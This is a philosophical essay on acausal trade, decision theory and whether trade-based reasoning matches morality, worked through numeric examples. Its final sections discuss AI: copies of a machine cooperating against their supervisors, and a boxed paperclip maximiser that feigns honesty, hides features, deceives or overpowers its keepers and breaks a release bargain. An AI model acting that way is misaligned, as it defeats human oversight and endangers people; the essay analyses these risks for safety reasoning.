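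They also imagine a $5 book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. Lives depend on the choice she is about to make, so it would seem reckless not to buy it. Yet buying the book and taking both boxes is worse by causal standards than just taking both, and buying it and taking one box is worse by evidential standards than just taking one. The purchase makes sense only if she should take into account her uncertainty about which theory is correct.

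Hedging between two theories of choice leads to a regress, because an agent who is unsure which theory is right should also be unsure how to weigh them, and then how to weigh the ways of weighing them. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that somebody will solve it. They therefore conclude only that if one ought to hedge, an altruist should generally do what evidential decision theory recommends.

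### Objections to the wager

To hedge, she must compare the stakes under the two theories. Such comparisons are notoriously hard between moral theories. It is unclear, for example, how many broken promises a utilitarian's extra unit of happiness is worth. MacAskill and colleagues think they are easier here, because both theories can use the same values. A life saved counts the same in each, and the theories differ only over which probabilities to use.

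A critic might say that this method will always favour evidential decision theory, because only that theory counts all the other agents. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the example of an evil twin. A woman can take a certain $10,000 for charity, or leave it in the hope of $20,000 from the predictor. Her twin faces the same choice with half the sums, will choose as she does, and will give the money to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The causal stakes for her are $10,000, while the twin reduces the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800. So the method doesn't always favour the evidential side. But it nearly always will in a world with a great many correlated agents, which is what worried the critic.

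Under the wager, tiny probabilities can also determine what we do. If she gave evidential decision theory a probability of one in a billion, about 11 billion weakly correlated agents would be enough to make her take one box. If the universe is infinite, any probability above zero is enough on at least one leading way of comparing infinite worlds, according to MacAskill and colleagues. That method compares the expected value of acts in larger and larger regions around the agent. Awkwardly, it implies that moving the same people to different places, without making anyone better or worse off, can change which act is better.

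Someone who finds this absurd could ignore theories she considers very improbable. But wherever she set the cut-off, a theory just above it could still determine her choices. If she has no cut-off, she can't just settle on evidential decision theory, because even more might depend on her choices under some stranger theory, and she would then have to follow that one instead.

Correlated agents may also do harm. Some might tend to do the opposite of whatever she does. MacAskill and colleagues think these are probably outnumbered, since she has no reason to think she is unusual. If they weren't outnumbered, even someone certain of evidential decision theory should take both boxes. Evil twins, who reason as she does but have bad aims, are more worrying, because how well an agent reasons may have little to do with what it wants. For every distant agent who reasons as she does and saves lives,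 there might be another who uses the doses to keep a tyrant's army alive.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that it would be a striking coincidence if the good and the harm cancelled out. But she also needs some idea of which is greater. If she thinks good twins are as likely to outnumber evil ones as to be outnumbered by the same amount, her expected gain from the others is zero, as in the first row of the table. She has some evidence that good twins are more common, since she knows of at least one agent with her way of reasoning and her values, herself. A slight imbalance would be enough for her to take one box. If 50.1% of a million correlated agents were good twins and the rest evil, good twins would outnumber evil ones by 2,000, and at a probability of 1% she should take one box. If 50.05% were good, the difference would be only 1,000, and at the same probability she should take both.

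It is also unclear what kind of "ought" the wager involves. When people are unsure which moral theory is true, philosophers often say that the true theory determines what they morally ought to do, while hedging is what they rationally ought to do. That distinction is harder to draw here, because theories of choice are already about rationality. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that evidential utilitarianism and causal utilitarianism might count as two different moral theories. A utilitarian unsure whether to help distant agents would then face a moral question, but a paperclip maximiser with the same doubts about causation would not.

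## Four cases in which trade and morality disagree

Acausal trade and ethics sometimes support different acts, so they are not the same thing. Among equals they often support the same ones, because someone who expects like-minded people to act as she does has a reason to be honest and generous. They differ when some of those affected can't trade, when the parties have unequal power, when a partner wants something terrible, and when someone gets their way by threatening harm.

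### Those with nothing to offer

Suppose Ada's civilisation can gain 10 units of its own good by building a dam. The lake behind it will drown a thousand grazing animals, which feel pain but will never think about distant minds. The animals can't do anything for her, so sparing them isn't evidence that they will. If none of the agents whose choices are correlated with hers cares about such animals either, she has no trading reason to spare them. Most people would say that drowning the animals counts against building the dam, whether or not anyone else cares about them.

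If someone does care, the animals gain some protection. Suppose Bo minds each animal's death as much as Ada would mind losing 0.02 units. A thousand deaths are then as bad for him as losing 20 units would be for Ada, so cooperators who weigh his wishes and Ada's equally won't build the dam. If he minded each death only a quarter as much, they would build it, though the animals would suffer just as much. Their pain counts only because Bo dislikes it, just as an attractive cliff would count only because he wanted to preserve it.

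Theories that base morality on agreement have long faced a similar objection. On a simple reading, they leave out animals, small children and people with severe mental disabilities, because none of them can make an agreement. Eggers, in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism*, rejects this reading as common but misguided. People can agree on rules that protect outsiders, as the members of a club might agree not to disturb the neighbours. This answer suits acausal trade, where nobody makes express agreements. But agents who don't care about animals would still need a reason to agree to spare them.

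Perhaps nearly all participants will care about suffering. A reader commenting on *acausal normalcy* reports that none of the moral philosophies they had studied opposed reducing suffering, except in special cases such as retribution. The reader also guesses that beings throughout the universe learn by reward and punishment, so concern about happiness and suffering may be common. The second point is weak, because a wolf can learn from its own pain without caring about the pain of the sheep it kills.

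Another reply relies on indirect reciprocity, in which the agents a cooperator helps needn't be the ones who help her. Oesterheld imagines the leader of a civilisation that finds a much more primitive one, which his advisers want to destroy for its resources. Most civilisations hide, so he doesn't know how many are stronger than his own. If leaders reason alike, his decision to attack is evidence that a stronger civilisation would attack him. Suppose he would gain 10 units by attacking and lose 100 if a stronger civilisation attacked him, and the decision correlation is 0.6. He should then leave the primitive civilisation alone if there is more than a one in six chance that a stronger one will find his.

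The primitive civilisation can't repay him, so this reply does cover some of the weak. It doesn't cover the grazing animals, because under Oesterheld's one exception, cooperators may exclude those who don't cooperate on these grounds at all. Ada can therefore drown the animals without getting evidence that stronger civilisations will harm hers, as long as those civilisations draw the line where she does. If they might see her people as she sees the animals, she has a reason to treat the animals well. With the numbers above, though, that reason is strong enough to stop her only if the chance that a stronger civilisation both finds hers and sees her people that way exceeds one in six.

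Oesterheld's character Luca shows how far trade can depart from ordinary morality about whom to help. Luca cares only about conscious experience and believes that ordinary computation can't produce it. He also thinks there may be universes made only of computation, whose inhabitants reason much as he does but feel nothing and can do nothing for him. Oesterheld, who doubts Luca's view of consciousness, argues that Luca should still promote what they want if he can do so easily, because other agents are then more likely to promote what he wants. So Luca has a trading reason to help beings he thinks have no feelings, but none to help a calf, which has feelings but doesn't reason in this way. Jeremy Bentham, by contrast, thought that what mattered about animals was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason.

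Acausal trade gives infants more protection than calves, because most infants will grow up to be reasoners and every human cooperator was once an infant. If earlier generations reasoned as an updateless cooperator does, a policy of neglecting infants would probably have killed her before she could think about policies. This gives her a reason to look after infants in general, but not to look after an infant who is certain to die young, since no adult cooperator was ever in that position. If she replies that she might have been that infant, she could equally say that she might have been a calf, and updateless decision theory doesn't tell her which possibility to take seriously.

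It would help only if she cared what would have happened to her as a calf. A paperclip maximiser that imagines having been a calf can't expect kindness to calves to produce more paperclips.

The trading view may require us to do too much for the dead. Some of them thought about what later generations would do, and they had great power over whether those generations would exist, so an updateless agent might honour their wishes. The reader who commented on *acausal normalcy* considers ancestors who favoured monogamy. If they valued it because it limited disease, we needn't continue it for their sake, since we now have other ways to limit disease. If they valued it for itself, cooperating with them might require us to continue it. The reader sees this as a conflict between powerful people in the past, who had strange norms, and less powerful people alive today.

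Ordinary morality also gives some weight to the wishes of the dead, as when an executor carries out a will. But few people would give those wishes more weight because the dead once had power over us, or think that a dead infant matters less than a dead king because the king could bargain.

### Shares of 60, 40 and 0

Suppose three civilisations care about what happens in an uninhabited region and have adopted one policy for it. Ada's civilisation has 60% of their combined resources, Bo's has 40%, and Dee's has none. They can open a mine in the region or plant a garden. The table shows what each civilisation would gain or lose from each option, assuming for now that their units are comparable.

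| | Ada (60%) | Bo (40%) | Dee (0%) | Average weighted by power | Average with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Mine** | 10 | 5 | −20 | 8 | −1.7 |
| **Garden** | 2 | 4 | 12 | 2.8 | 6 |

They open the mine if they weight everyone's gains by power, and plant the garden if they weight them equally. Weighting by power gives Dee's loss no weight, so the mine would still score 8 if she lost 20 million units. For the garden to score higher, she would need about 14% of the total weight, taken proportionally from Ada and Bo.

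Bargainers have reasons to prefer giving more weight to the values of more powerful parties. A rich party may refuse to join on equal terms, as the millionaire in Oesterheld's example does. Oesterheld adds that someone with widely held values may also have little reason to join. If another agent with exactly her utility function is already taking part, joining may gain her nothing more, unless the gains to her values grow with the resources of the participants who hold them.

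He mentions the Shapley value, which measures how much each party contributes, as a possible model. It is the amount a party adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join. Suppose Ada could produce 60 units alone, Bo could produce 40 alone, and together they could produce 130. Ada adds 60 if she joins before Bo and 90 if she joins after him, so her value is 75. Bo's is 55. Dee adds nothing no matter when she joins, so hers is 0.

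*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, the sequel to the CLR post discussed earlier, also starts by weighting values by how common they are among cooperators and how much influence their holders have. It then adjusts the weights so that everyone gains enough to make joining worthwhile. The adjustment protects values that are rare or hard to serve, but it doesn't help Dee, because nobody needs to persuade her to join.

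Moral views don't all require equal weights. Someone who thinks people may keep what they have earned might give Ada more say over how to use her own resources. But hardly anyone thinks a loss should get no weight just because the person who suffers it is powerless.

People who think trade and morality match can reply that agents who didn't know their own power would choose to give everyone equal weight. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* gives the example of two brothers who share a pizza, where one is hungrier and likes pizza more. Before they knew which brother that would be, each would have gained on average from a plan to give the hungrier one more. Oesterheld likewise says that equal weights seem reasonable to someone who doesn't yet know her position or resources, and that this argument has extra appeal for updateless reasoners. If Ada thought she was equally likely to be in any of the three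 positions, she would expect to gain 6 units from the garden and lose 1.7 from the mine.

This argument depends mainly on the equal chances. If she gave herself only a 5% chance of being in Dee's position, and divided the rest 60–40 between the other two, the mine would be worth 6.6 to her and the garden about 3.3. The brothers may once have been unable to tell who would be hungrier, but she can't appeal to a time when she didn't know who she was. Someone who insists on equal chances because everybody matters equally has assumed the moral conclusion.

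*Commenting on MSR, Part 2* also doubts that a true original position exists, except on an extreme view in which agents set aside everything they have learned about the world. Even someone who has hardly thought about compromise will have a rough idea of whether her values would gain from it. If she commits to a policy because she expects to gain, she can't assume that those who expect to lose will do the same. If the compromise gives everyone's values equal weight, weaker agents expect to gain, and stronger agents have little reason to care whether the weaker ones commit.

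The post uses "superrationalizing" to mean following a different rule from the one you think you are following. In its example, people whose priorities most cooperators share are tempted to think crudely about what everyone wants, because crude thinking favours popular priorities. They then assume that others will think crudely too, but the others don't have the same reason to and may take more care. A strong civilisation could make the same mistake by adopting weights that suit it and calling them neutral.

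A better version of the argument relies on ignorance that agents really have. In a large universe, agents with Ada's values are probably weak somewhere, and a civilisation that looks strong to itself may be weak compared with others. The reader who commented on *acausal normalcy* thinks that powerful beings have less interest in cooperating, and that a being who knew it was all-powerful would probably have none. Such a being is probably impossible, and lesser ones are unsure of their rank. Some may also risk punishment from beings who care enough about honour to punish defectors even when doing so hurts the punisher. The reader doubts that these considerations exactly cancel out the advantages of power, and concludes that the norms of the powerful should count for more, though slightly less than in proportion to their power. This would move some weight from Ada to Bo, but Dee would get none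 unless the rule also gave weight to those with no power at all.

Civilisations might also learn which of them is strongest. Oesterheld suggests that they might hide partly so that nobody knows who would win a fight. If they all displayed their strength, the strongest would see that it had nothing to fear. It would then have no reason to be friendly, unless it was updateless or had already committed itself. On most moral views, Dee would still have a claim to consideration after everyone found out who was strongest.

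Equal weights have their own problem, because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of Ada's figures by ten would describe the same preferences, but the mine would then beat the garden by 85 to 36. A common remedy is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. Oesterheld objects that this can favour some people heavily. Suppose one agent cares mainly about something that can hardly ever be achieved, while another sorts all outcomes into good and bad, and most decisions affect which kind she gets. Maximising the sum would nearly always favour the second agent. He suggests that everyone should instead gain equally from the compromise, but that requires a baseline, which again depends on what each party could do alone. A moralist can say that Dee's loss is large because of what it does to her life, but an agent who is only bargaining has no use for that comparison.

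### Serving values one finds evil

Suppose Ada wants there to be as little suffering as possible. Distant sadists could relieve 30 units of suffering in their region, and she could please them by causing 10 units in hers. With a decision correlation of 0.6, her torturing someone is evidence of an expected 18 fewer units of suffering in their region, a net reduction of 8. If she applies decision theory to her aim, she should do it. Many people would refuse to torture anyone on such terms, even if they were sure that the sadists would do their part.

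A consequentialist may see no disagreement here, because there is less suffering in total. So trade conflicts here only with moral views that forbid certain acts. Even these views can allow some morally dubious trades. Ord notes that someone might think it wrong to tell a lie herself to prevent suffering, but not wrong to persuade someone else to tell it. If Ada felt the same way about cruelty, she could accept a trade in which only her partner did harm.

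Even a consequentialist should hesitate, because the torture is certain and the benefit depends on a correlation that nobody has measured. If the correlation were 0.3, Ada would cause 10 units of suffering to prevent an expected 9. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* similarly argues that agents who are best placed to do something neutral or bad by their own standards need to be particularly confident that this sort of cooperation works.

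Ord is confident that moral trade will do little harm to outsiders, partly because he expects many trades to please them too. Trade could also make things worse according to the correct morality, if there is one, even if nobody believes in it. Ord thinks this is also unlikely, because our moral views probably cluster near the correct one. If they systematically pointed away from it, moral education and strength of will would also make things worse, and it would be hard to blame trade in particular.

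This defence is plausible for trade between people on Earth, but distant traders may not resemble us. In a comment on Critch's post, Wei Dai wrote that he thought human civilisation faced a very high risk from AI and saw no reason to think that we were unusual. Many of our potential partners, perhaps most, might therefore be AI systems with goals that their makers never intended. We have no reason to expect such goals to cluster near the correct morality.

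Most of these systems would probably be indifferent to suffering, like the paperclip maximiser, and few would enjoy it. More of Ada's partners would then want something pointless than something cruel. But if such systems held most of the resources, a compromise weighted by power could require her to devote most of her own to things that no human values, while people near her needed help.

She might avoid this by dealing only with values she knows. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* recommends that people consider only the values they can observe on Earth, since those are the ones they understand well enough to serve. Civilisations with completely alien values would then probably also stick to the values they know. This rule excludes the unfamiliar machines but not sadists, because some people on Earth are sadists.

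A better reply is that a compromise would usually rule out cruelty, because most participants would hate it. Oesterheld's rules of thumb include not harming other prominent values for a comparatively small gain. Suppose each sadist values an hour of torture at 10 units and everyone else dislikes it by 1 unit. With equal weights, torture lowers the total as long as fewer than one participant in eleven is a sadist. If one in ten were a sadist, the same reasoning would favor torture, but most people don't think the wrongness of torture depends on how many sadists there are. The victim's agony would also count only if a participant, whether the victim or someone else, minded it.

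Critch suggests that civilisations might refuse some kinds of trade, which could change this. Suppose a civilisation gains 20 units from trading in torture and 30 from help that others give it for different reasons. If a share e of that help comes from civilisations that withhold it from anyone they expect to torture, the civilisation loses 30e units by trading in torture and does better to stop when e is more than two thirds. The civilisations that refuse also lose whatever the torturers would have done for them, so they need to care about the victims or fear becoming victims themselves. Refusal therefore lets civilisations enforce only the moral aims they already have.

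Ada also has to be careful about why she refuses a partner. If she refuses partners because their values disgust her, her refusal is evidence that others are refusing partners like her. She needs a rule she would be content for everyone to follow, such as refusing anyone who harms outsiders without their consent. But her dam would harm the animals in her valley, and they are outsiders too. If she wants to build it and still refuse the sadists, she has to say which outsiders count. A paperclip maximiser could follow the same rule while holding that none of them do.

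### Threats

So far each party has offered the other something. A distant civilisation might instead gain 90 units if Ada obeyed it, and plan to destroy something she cares about in its own region if she refuses. Carrying out the threat would cost it 10 units. Nobody sends a message, so Ada has to work out for herself that the threat exists, and the civilisation has to predict how she will respond. If y is the probability that she obeys, then making the threat is worth

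90y − 10(1 − y) = 100y − 10.

This is positive only if she gives in more than 10% of the time. At 30% the threat is worth 20 units, and at 5% it loses 5. A policy of refusing therefore removes the incentive to threaten her, provided the other civilisation can predict it.

The threshold depends on how much the threat costs to carry out and how much the threatener demands. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice threatens to press a button that would cost her $500 and destroy Bob's $10,000 unless he sends her $1,000. By the same calculation, the threat is profitable only if people in Bob's position give in more than a third of the time.

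Suppose Ada would lose 90 units by obeying and 200 if the destruction happened. A causal reasoner ignores the threat, because nothing she does can affect what happens so far away. An evidential reasoner who has worked out that the threat exists may give in, because the reasoning that lets her trade with distant strangers also makes her vulnerable to their threats. If she thinks the destruction is 80% likely if she refuses and 5% likely if she obeys, she expects to lose 160 units by refusing and 100 by obeying.

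An updateless reasoner compares policies. If she always obeys, every civilisation that might threaten her does so, and each costs her 90. If she always refuses, the only ones that still threaten her are those that would do so whatever she did. If these make up a share c of all the civilisations that might threaten her, refusing costs her an average of 200c per civilisation, so it is the better policy as long as c is below 45%. Critch's preference for shared norms over deals with particular partners also helps here, since nearly all civilisations could accept a norm against threats.

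So far, trade and morality largely agree about what the target should do. A rule utilitarian could support refusing for the same reason that some governments refuse to pay ransoms. They disagree about what the threatener should do. If targets obey 30% of the time, decision theory gives a civilisation that cares only about its own good a reason to threaten them. Most people would say it shouldn't, however much it would gain.

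The best reply is that a civilisation that makes threats has evidence that others like it do too. With the figures above, a threat gains its maker 20 units on average, and the target loses 167. So a civilisation that could just as easily be a target should refrain if doing so makes it more than about 12 percentage points less likely to face such a threat itself. This gives most civilisations a good reason to refrain, but it gives none to a civilisation so strong, or so indifferent to distant events, that nobody else can destroy anything it values. That civilisation might still refrain if it were updateless and thought it could have been weaker, but its decision would again depend on how much ignorance it imagines.

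A norm that allows trade and forbids threats also has to distinguish between them, since "I will do this if you do that" could be either. One way is to call a proposal an offer if the recipient is better off when others know that she accepts such proposals, and a threat if she is better off when they know that she refuses.

Suppose a man plays the drums every evening and will stop for £10. If he loves drumming, he will keep playing even if his neighbour never pays, so he is making an offer. If he hates drumming and plays only to get the money, he will soon stop if his neighbour never pays, so he is making a threat. He proposes the same deal at the same price in both cases. Telling the offer from the threat requires knowing what he would do if he expected no payment, but it doesn't require any moral premise.

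Ord's worry about bad incentives is one such case. Someone who thinks that animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian like Victoria will pay him to stop. To her he would look like any other partner in a moral trade, though by this test he is threatening her. Ord doesn't expect such people to make moral trade harmful overall, because vegetarians would stop making offers if they strongly believed that the offers made things worse. But Victoria may find it hard to know whether he would have eaten meat anyway. It is even harder to know what a distant civilisation would have done if nobody traded. Treutlein lists how to model agents' default actions as an open issue in his work.

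Even with all the facts, the test doesn't match the moral distinction between acceptable and unacceptable threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that the distinctions between extortion, trade and "legitimate" threats such as criminal prosecution are blurred. If the state punishes thieves only to deter them, a thief would be better off if everyone knew he ignored the threat of prison. The test therefore puts the state's threat in the same category as Alice's. Most people think the state may threaten a thief but Alice may not threaten Bob, because Bob has a right to his money and the thief has no right to other people's.

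The test can also be too lenient. Suppose a boat owner finds a man drowning and demands his life savings in return for a rescue. If the owner would otherwise sail on, this is an offer, because refusing it leaves the man no worse off than if it had never been made. Many people would condemn the owner almost as harshly as a robber, because they think he had a duty to help. So we can distinguish threats from offers without moral premises, but telling acceptable pressure from wrongful pressure requires saying what people have a right to.

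### Verdicts, explanations and authority

The case of the drowned animals is the most direct counterexample to the claim that morality's verdicts reduce to those of trade. If no participant cares about the animals, morality gives a reason to spare them that trade does not. If someone does care, the verdicts may agree, but trade still does not explain the moral verdict, because the animals' suffering matters to the traders only through someone else's preferences.

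Unequal power also weakens the case for reducing moral verdicts to what agents would agree to in trade, unless agents choose as if they were equally likely to be anyone. If they choose this way because everyone's interests deserve equal weight, the verdicts match only because of a moral premise, so the match doesn't help someone who wants to derive morality from trade.

Trades with sadists refute the claim that moral verdicts reduce to acausal trade, but only for people who think some acts are wrong whatever the gain. For consequentialists, these trades instead show that acausal trade gives the wrong explanation for moral verdicts. A consequentialist and a trader may both reject torture when sadists are rare, but the trader rejects it because too few participants want it, and the consequentialist because of what it does to the victim.

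Threats are the strongest case against the view that morality's authority reduces to trade. A civilisation that nobody can harm may have no trading reason to stop making threats that pay, but on the common view morality binds it as much as anyone. Threats that pay also count against reducing trade to morality, as does Luca's help for beings he thinks feel nothing. In both cases, prediction or correlation gives an agent a reason to act that few moral views would recognise as a moral reason.

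## What changes with the classification

Two people can send the same help to the same distant strangers, one for moral reasons and the other as a trade. An onlooker couldn't tell them apart until new information led one of them to act differently.

### What would change her mind

Ada's civilisation can make 10 units of its own good or 30 of Bo's. If she helps him as a trade, the correlation between their decisions has to be above one third for the trade to be worthwhile, and a convincing proof that it was zero would leave her with no reason to help. If she helps because she cares about Bo's people, the proof is irrelevant. Other discoveries would affect that reason but not her reason to trade.

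| What she learns | Her reason from trade | Her reason from concern for Bo's people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's choices are correlated with hers | Disappears | Stays |
| Which choice Bo has made | Disappears, unless she is updateless | Stays |
| Bo's people can't feel anything | Stays | Disappears, if she cares only about feelings |
| Bo's people want something that is bad for them | Stays | Weakens or disappears |

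Most of us would have a bit of both reasons. Let w be how much Ada cares about a unit of Bo's good compared with a unit of her own, and let c be the correlation. Helping costs her 10 units and gives Bo 30. If Bo helps too, she receives 30 units and he gives up 10, which she also minds a little. She should help when

30w − 10 + c(30 − 10w) > 0.

If she doesn't care about Bo at all (w = 0), c must be above one third, as before. If w is 0.2, c only has to be above one seventh. If w is above one third, she should help even if c is zero. Suppose w is 0.2 and she thinks c is 0.3. Helping is then worth 4.4 units to her, so she helps, and she may well think of herself as generous. If she learns that c is actually zero, helping is worth −4 and she stops, although she cares about Bo as much as before.

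Philosophical argument can also change her mind. If she became certain that causal decision theory was correct, she would no longer have the trading reason, though the argument in "The Evidentialist's Wager" might preserve it if she were only nearly certain.

What an agent knows about her own position also matters. Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons to follow cosmic norms hold only for someone who is uncertain in particular ways, and that a better-informed humanity might lose them. A moral being might therefore want us to choose while we are still behind a veil of ignorance, where self-interest and morality are closer together. Someone who has moral reasons for wanting her descendants to respect the norms shouldn't count on self-interest to persuade them, because they may find that following the norms doesn't benefit them.

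### One per cent or thirty per cent

The classification also affects how much weight someone should give to values they don't share. Suppose Ada is 99% sure that only welfare matters in itself. She gives the remaining 1% to the view that wilderness matters too, even a desert where nothing lives. Of the agents whose choices are correlated with hers, 30% are certain that only wilderness matters, and the other 70% think as she does. She can leave a desert untouched, which preserves 10 units of wilderness but reduces welfare by 1 unit, where the units are assumed to be comparable for simplicity.

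If she weights the two values by her credence in them, leaving the desert alone gains 0.1 and loses 0.99, so she builds on it. If she weights them by how common they are, leaving it alone gains 3 and loses 0.7, so she doesn't build. She would want 99 units of wilderness for each unit of welfare she gave up under the first weighting, but a little over 2.3 would be enough under the second.

These weights measure different things. Her credence is how likely she thinks it is that wilderness really matters, which is what she needs if she is trying to do the right thing under moral uncertainty. The prevalence is how many potential partners want it, whether or not they are right. A moral view that nobody else holds could deserve a credence of 10% and still have no weight in a trade. In Treutlein's model, a type of agent that one believes to have no members can't benefit anyone. Conversely, green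 triangles could have plenty of weight in a trade without anybody thinking that they matter morally.

A trader has to consider resources and similarity of reasoning as well as prevalence. If the wilderness lovers have half as many resources each as the others, their share of the total falls from 30% to about 18%. If also only a third of them reason enough like Ada for her choice to be evidence of theirs, it falls to about 7%. Treutlein argues that doubts of this kind need no separate treatment, because a trader can build them into her beliefs about how common each type of agent is. At 7%, Ada builds on the desert after all, since leaving it alone would gain her about 0.67 and lose her about 0.93. Her decision changes even though her credence in the value of wilderness stays at 1%.

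She could reasonably take both considerations into account, but she could easily count the same thing twice. Suppose she gives wilderness its 30% and finds that sparing the desert scores 2.3. If she then adds the value of the welfare that wilderness lovers elsewhere will probably promote in return, she counts their help twice, because the hope of that help was her reason for raising the weight from 1% to 30%. Alternatively, she can use her own credences, on which sparing the desert scores −0.89, and add the expected help separately. She should then spare the desert if the help is worth more than 0.89 to her. Either method is defensible if she doesn't mix them.

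Disagreement causes a subtler kind of double counting. On learning that 30% of these agents believe in wilderness, Ada might reasonably become less sure of her own view. Say her credence in wilderness rises to about 10%. If everyone who thinks as she does makes the same change, she might calculate the total support for wilderness as

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 100% = 37%.

The same sum gave 30.7% before anybody changed their mind. The wilderness lovers have also learned that most agents disagree with them. If everyone moves three tenths of the way towards the average view, Ada's credence rises to about 10% and theirs falls to about 79%, so the total is still 30.7%. Ada got 37% because she counted the wilderness lovers once as evidence and again as partners, but forgot that they would treat her own side's views as evidence too.

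The two classifications also give different advice about persuasion. If Ada is sure that welfare is what matters, convincing others looks like one of the best things she could do. Treutlein, following Oesterheld, warns that some kinds of moral advocacy could become ineffective for a trader. Her campaigning for welfare is evidence that others are campaigning for wilderness, and the campaigns may cancel out. She may do better to spend the money on something both sides like.

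### Three women and an octopus

How much acausal trade adds depends on what a person already cares about. One woman might care only about the people of her own town. A second might want creatures like humans to flourish wherever they live, and give no weight to other creatures. A third might want as much welfare as possible, no matter whose it is.

Each woman can use her resources to produce 10 units of welfare for people in her town or 30 units for the octopuses in a nearby bay. Some distant civilisations of octopus-like beings care only about their own kind, and could give 30 units to the apes on their planets instead of 10 to themselves. Her third option is to carve prime numbers into a cliff, which is worth 30 units to another distant civilisation that loves carved mathematics. That civilisation could produce 30 units of welfare for apes instead of 10 units of carvings for itself. The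 correlation is 0.5 in every case, and the table shows what each woman gains or loses by her own standards.

| She cares about | Octopuses, no correlation | Octopuses, correlation 0.5 | Carvings, no correlation | Carvings, correlation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her town | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Humanlike creatures everywhere | −10 | 5 | −10 | 5 |
| All welfare | 20 | 30 | −10 | 5 |

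The first woman gains nothing from acausal trade, because she doesn't care about anything that happens far away. If she ought to be kinder to octopuses, the reason must be a moral one.

The second woman changes the most. She starts looking after octopuses for the sake of distant apes, which makes the octopuses 30 units better off. Any neighbours who think she has become a better person would be wrong about her motives.

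The third woman would have helped the octopuses even without the correlation, since 30 units of welfare are better than 10, so the correlation only strengthens her case for doing it. Nobody near her will enjoy the carvings, the people who want them will never see them, and on her view they have no value. She still has a reason to make them, because doing so is evidence that 15 more units of welfare will exist somewhere else. So even someone who is already impartial about welfare can gain a reason to promote other things. Trade makes the third woman behave less like a utilitarian, although it has the opposite effect on the second.

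As in Treutlein's model, the carvings are worth making only if agents who share her aims don't greatly outnumber the lovers of mathematics. If she were impartial about everyone's preferences rather than their welfare, she would have counted the wish for carvings from the beginning.

The gains also depend on how quickly each woman gets enough of what she wants. According to Treutlein, the gains from trade are larger if the value of resources grows with their logarithm, so that each doubling adds the same value, than if it grows with their square root. They also shrink more slowly as partners become rarer. With logarithmic returns, someone who gives up one of 100 galaxies loses about 0.01 units of value, while someone with only one galaxy gains about 0.69 from a second. The second woman may well value resources this way, if a modest number of flourishing people in each place would content her.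 The third is less likely to, because for her the last happy life counts as much as the first.

### Values, a decision theory or deference

Treutlein and Bostrom both draw conclusions about artificial intelligence, where the classification affects which motives developers need to build into a machine. Bostrom expects superintelligent machines to recognise whatever reasons there are for following cosmic norms. A machine can be expected to act on prudential reasons for the sake of its own goals, but it will act on moral reasons only if it already has moral motives.

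Someone who takes the trading view might therefore focus on how the machine makes decisions. Treutlein says that if the gains from cooperation are vast, it becomes more important for AI systems to follow the views on decision theory and ECL that humans would hold after ideal reflection. People might reject evidential reasoning after such reflection, so this isn't quite a recommendation to build machines that use it. He also warns that promoting ECL could backfire by making other risks from advanced AI worse. For example, copies of a machine that can cooperate without communicating could cooperate against the people who supervise them.

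*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that we can't assume competition will produce the right decision theory on its own. Agents who follow an acausal theory maximise expected utility as that theory calculates it, but they won't necessarily acquire more material resources than their rivals.

Bostrom recommends building a "good cosmic citizen", a machine that respects the host's norms and contributes to the common good. The norms might let it use some of its resources for its own purposes. If members of the host were in conflict, it could try to help them settle, as a neutral country sometimes does, though he warns that clumsy meddling can do harm. He suspects that the host would care less about what the machine's goals are than about how cooperative it is. Its cooperativeness might depend on its decision theory and on how easily its goals can be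 satisfied. Most humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100, which makes us comparatively easy to live with. It may also be technically easier to build a machine with modest wants than one that fully shares human aims.

Sharing the host's values could even be the wrong goal. Suppose every member of the host wants a high reward for itself. A new machine that also wanted a high reward for itself would in a sense have the same values, but be of no use to them. They would prefer one that wanted *them* to have high rewards.

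Three such machines would treat the octopuses in the bay differently. One that values welfare looks after them whatever it learns about distant civilisations. One that has only a decision theory and a goal of making paperclips looks after them for as long as it expects to get paperclips in return. One that defers to cosmic norms looks after them if it thinks the norms require it, and could stop if it came to think otherwise. The first is the safest for the octopuses, if its makers can give it the values they intended. Giving a machine a decision theory or a habit of deference may be easier, but the octopuses' safety would then depend on facts that nobody on Earth knows.

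### Would a paperclip maximiser spare us?

People could soon be in the octopuses' position if they built a powerful machine with the wrong goals. Some have hoped that such a machine would leave humanity a few stars anyway, because agents with a sophisticated decision theory cooperate. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, calls this a misunderstanding. A paperclip maximiser cooperates with its equals because it gets more paperclips that way, and it will turn people into paperclips if that gets it more.

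Soares illustrates the point with a variant of Newcomb's problem. Somebody puts a million dollars in the first box without predicting anything, and offers the agent the first box or both. An agent who takes one box in the usual problem takes both here, because the million no longer depends on her choice. Similarly, she defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, at least if nobody else's behaviour depends on how she treats rocks. He thinks that people who launch a machine without knowing what it will do later are in the position of the rock.

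To see what a bargain would take, imagine that people have sealed the machine in a computer and want half of the reachable universe in return for its release. Let r be the chance that they release a machine that would keep the bargain, and t the chance that they release one that would break it. Keeping the bargain gets the machine half a universe if they let it out, and breaking it gets the whole. It should keep the bargain only when

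r/2 > t, that is, when r > 2t.

So people must be more than twice as likely to release an honest machine as a treacherous one. Suppose they can't tell the two apart. They guess that the machine has an even chance of being honest, expect a quarter of the universe on average, and decide that it's a good offer. They would have released either kind, so r and t are equal and the machine does better by cheating.

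A machine that could profit from keeping its word has a reason to let people see that it would. Soares answers that it has an even stronger reason to look honest when it isn't. It might contain a hidden feature that other superintelligences would notice and people would miss, then cooperate with anyone able to find it and cheat everyone else. To rule this out, people would have to understand the machine in great depth. They would also have to specify what they wanted done with their half in terms the machine couldn't misinterpret. Anyone who could do all that, he argues, could build a kind machine to begin with and wouldn't need the bargain. In practice, he expects the machine to deceive or overpower its keepers long before they agree on terms.

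His critics mostly accept this for half a universe. They think it proves much less about tiny shares, such as a millionth or a trillionth of the machine's resources. If people ask for a share f, the machine keeps the bargain when

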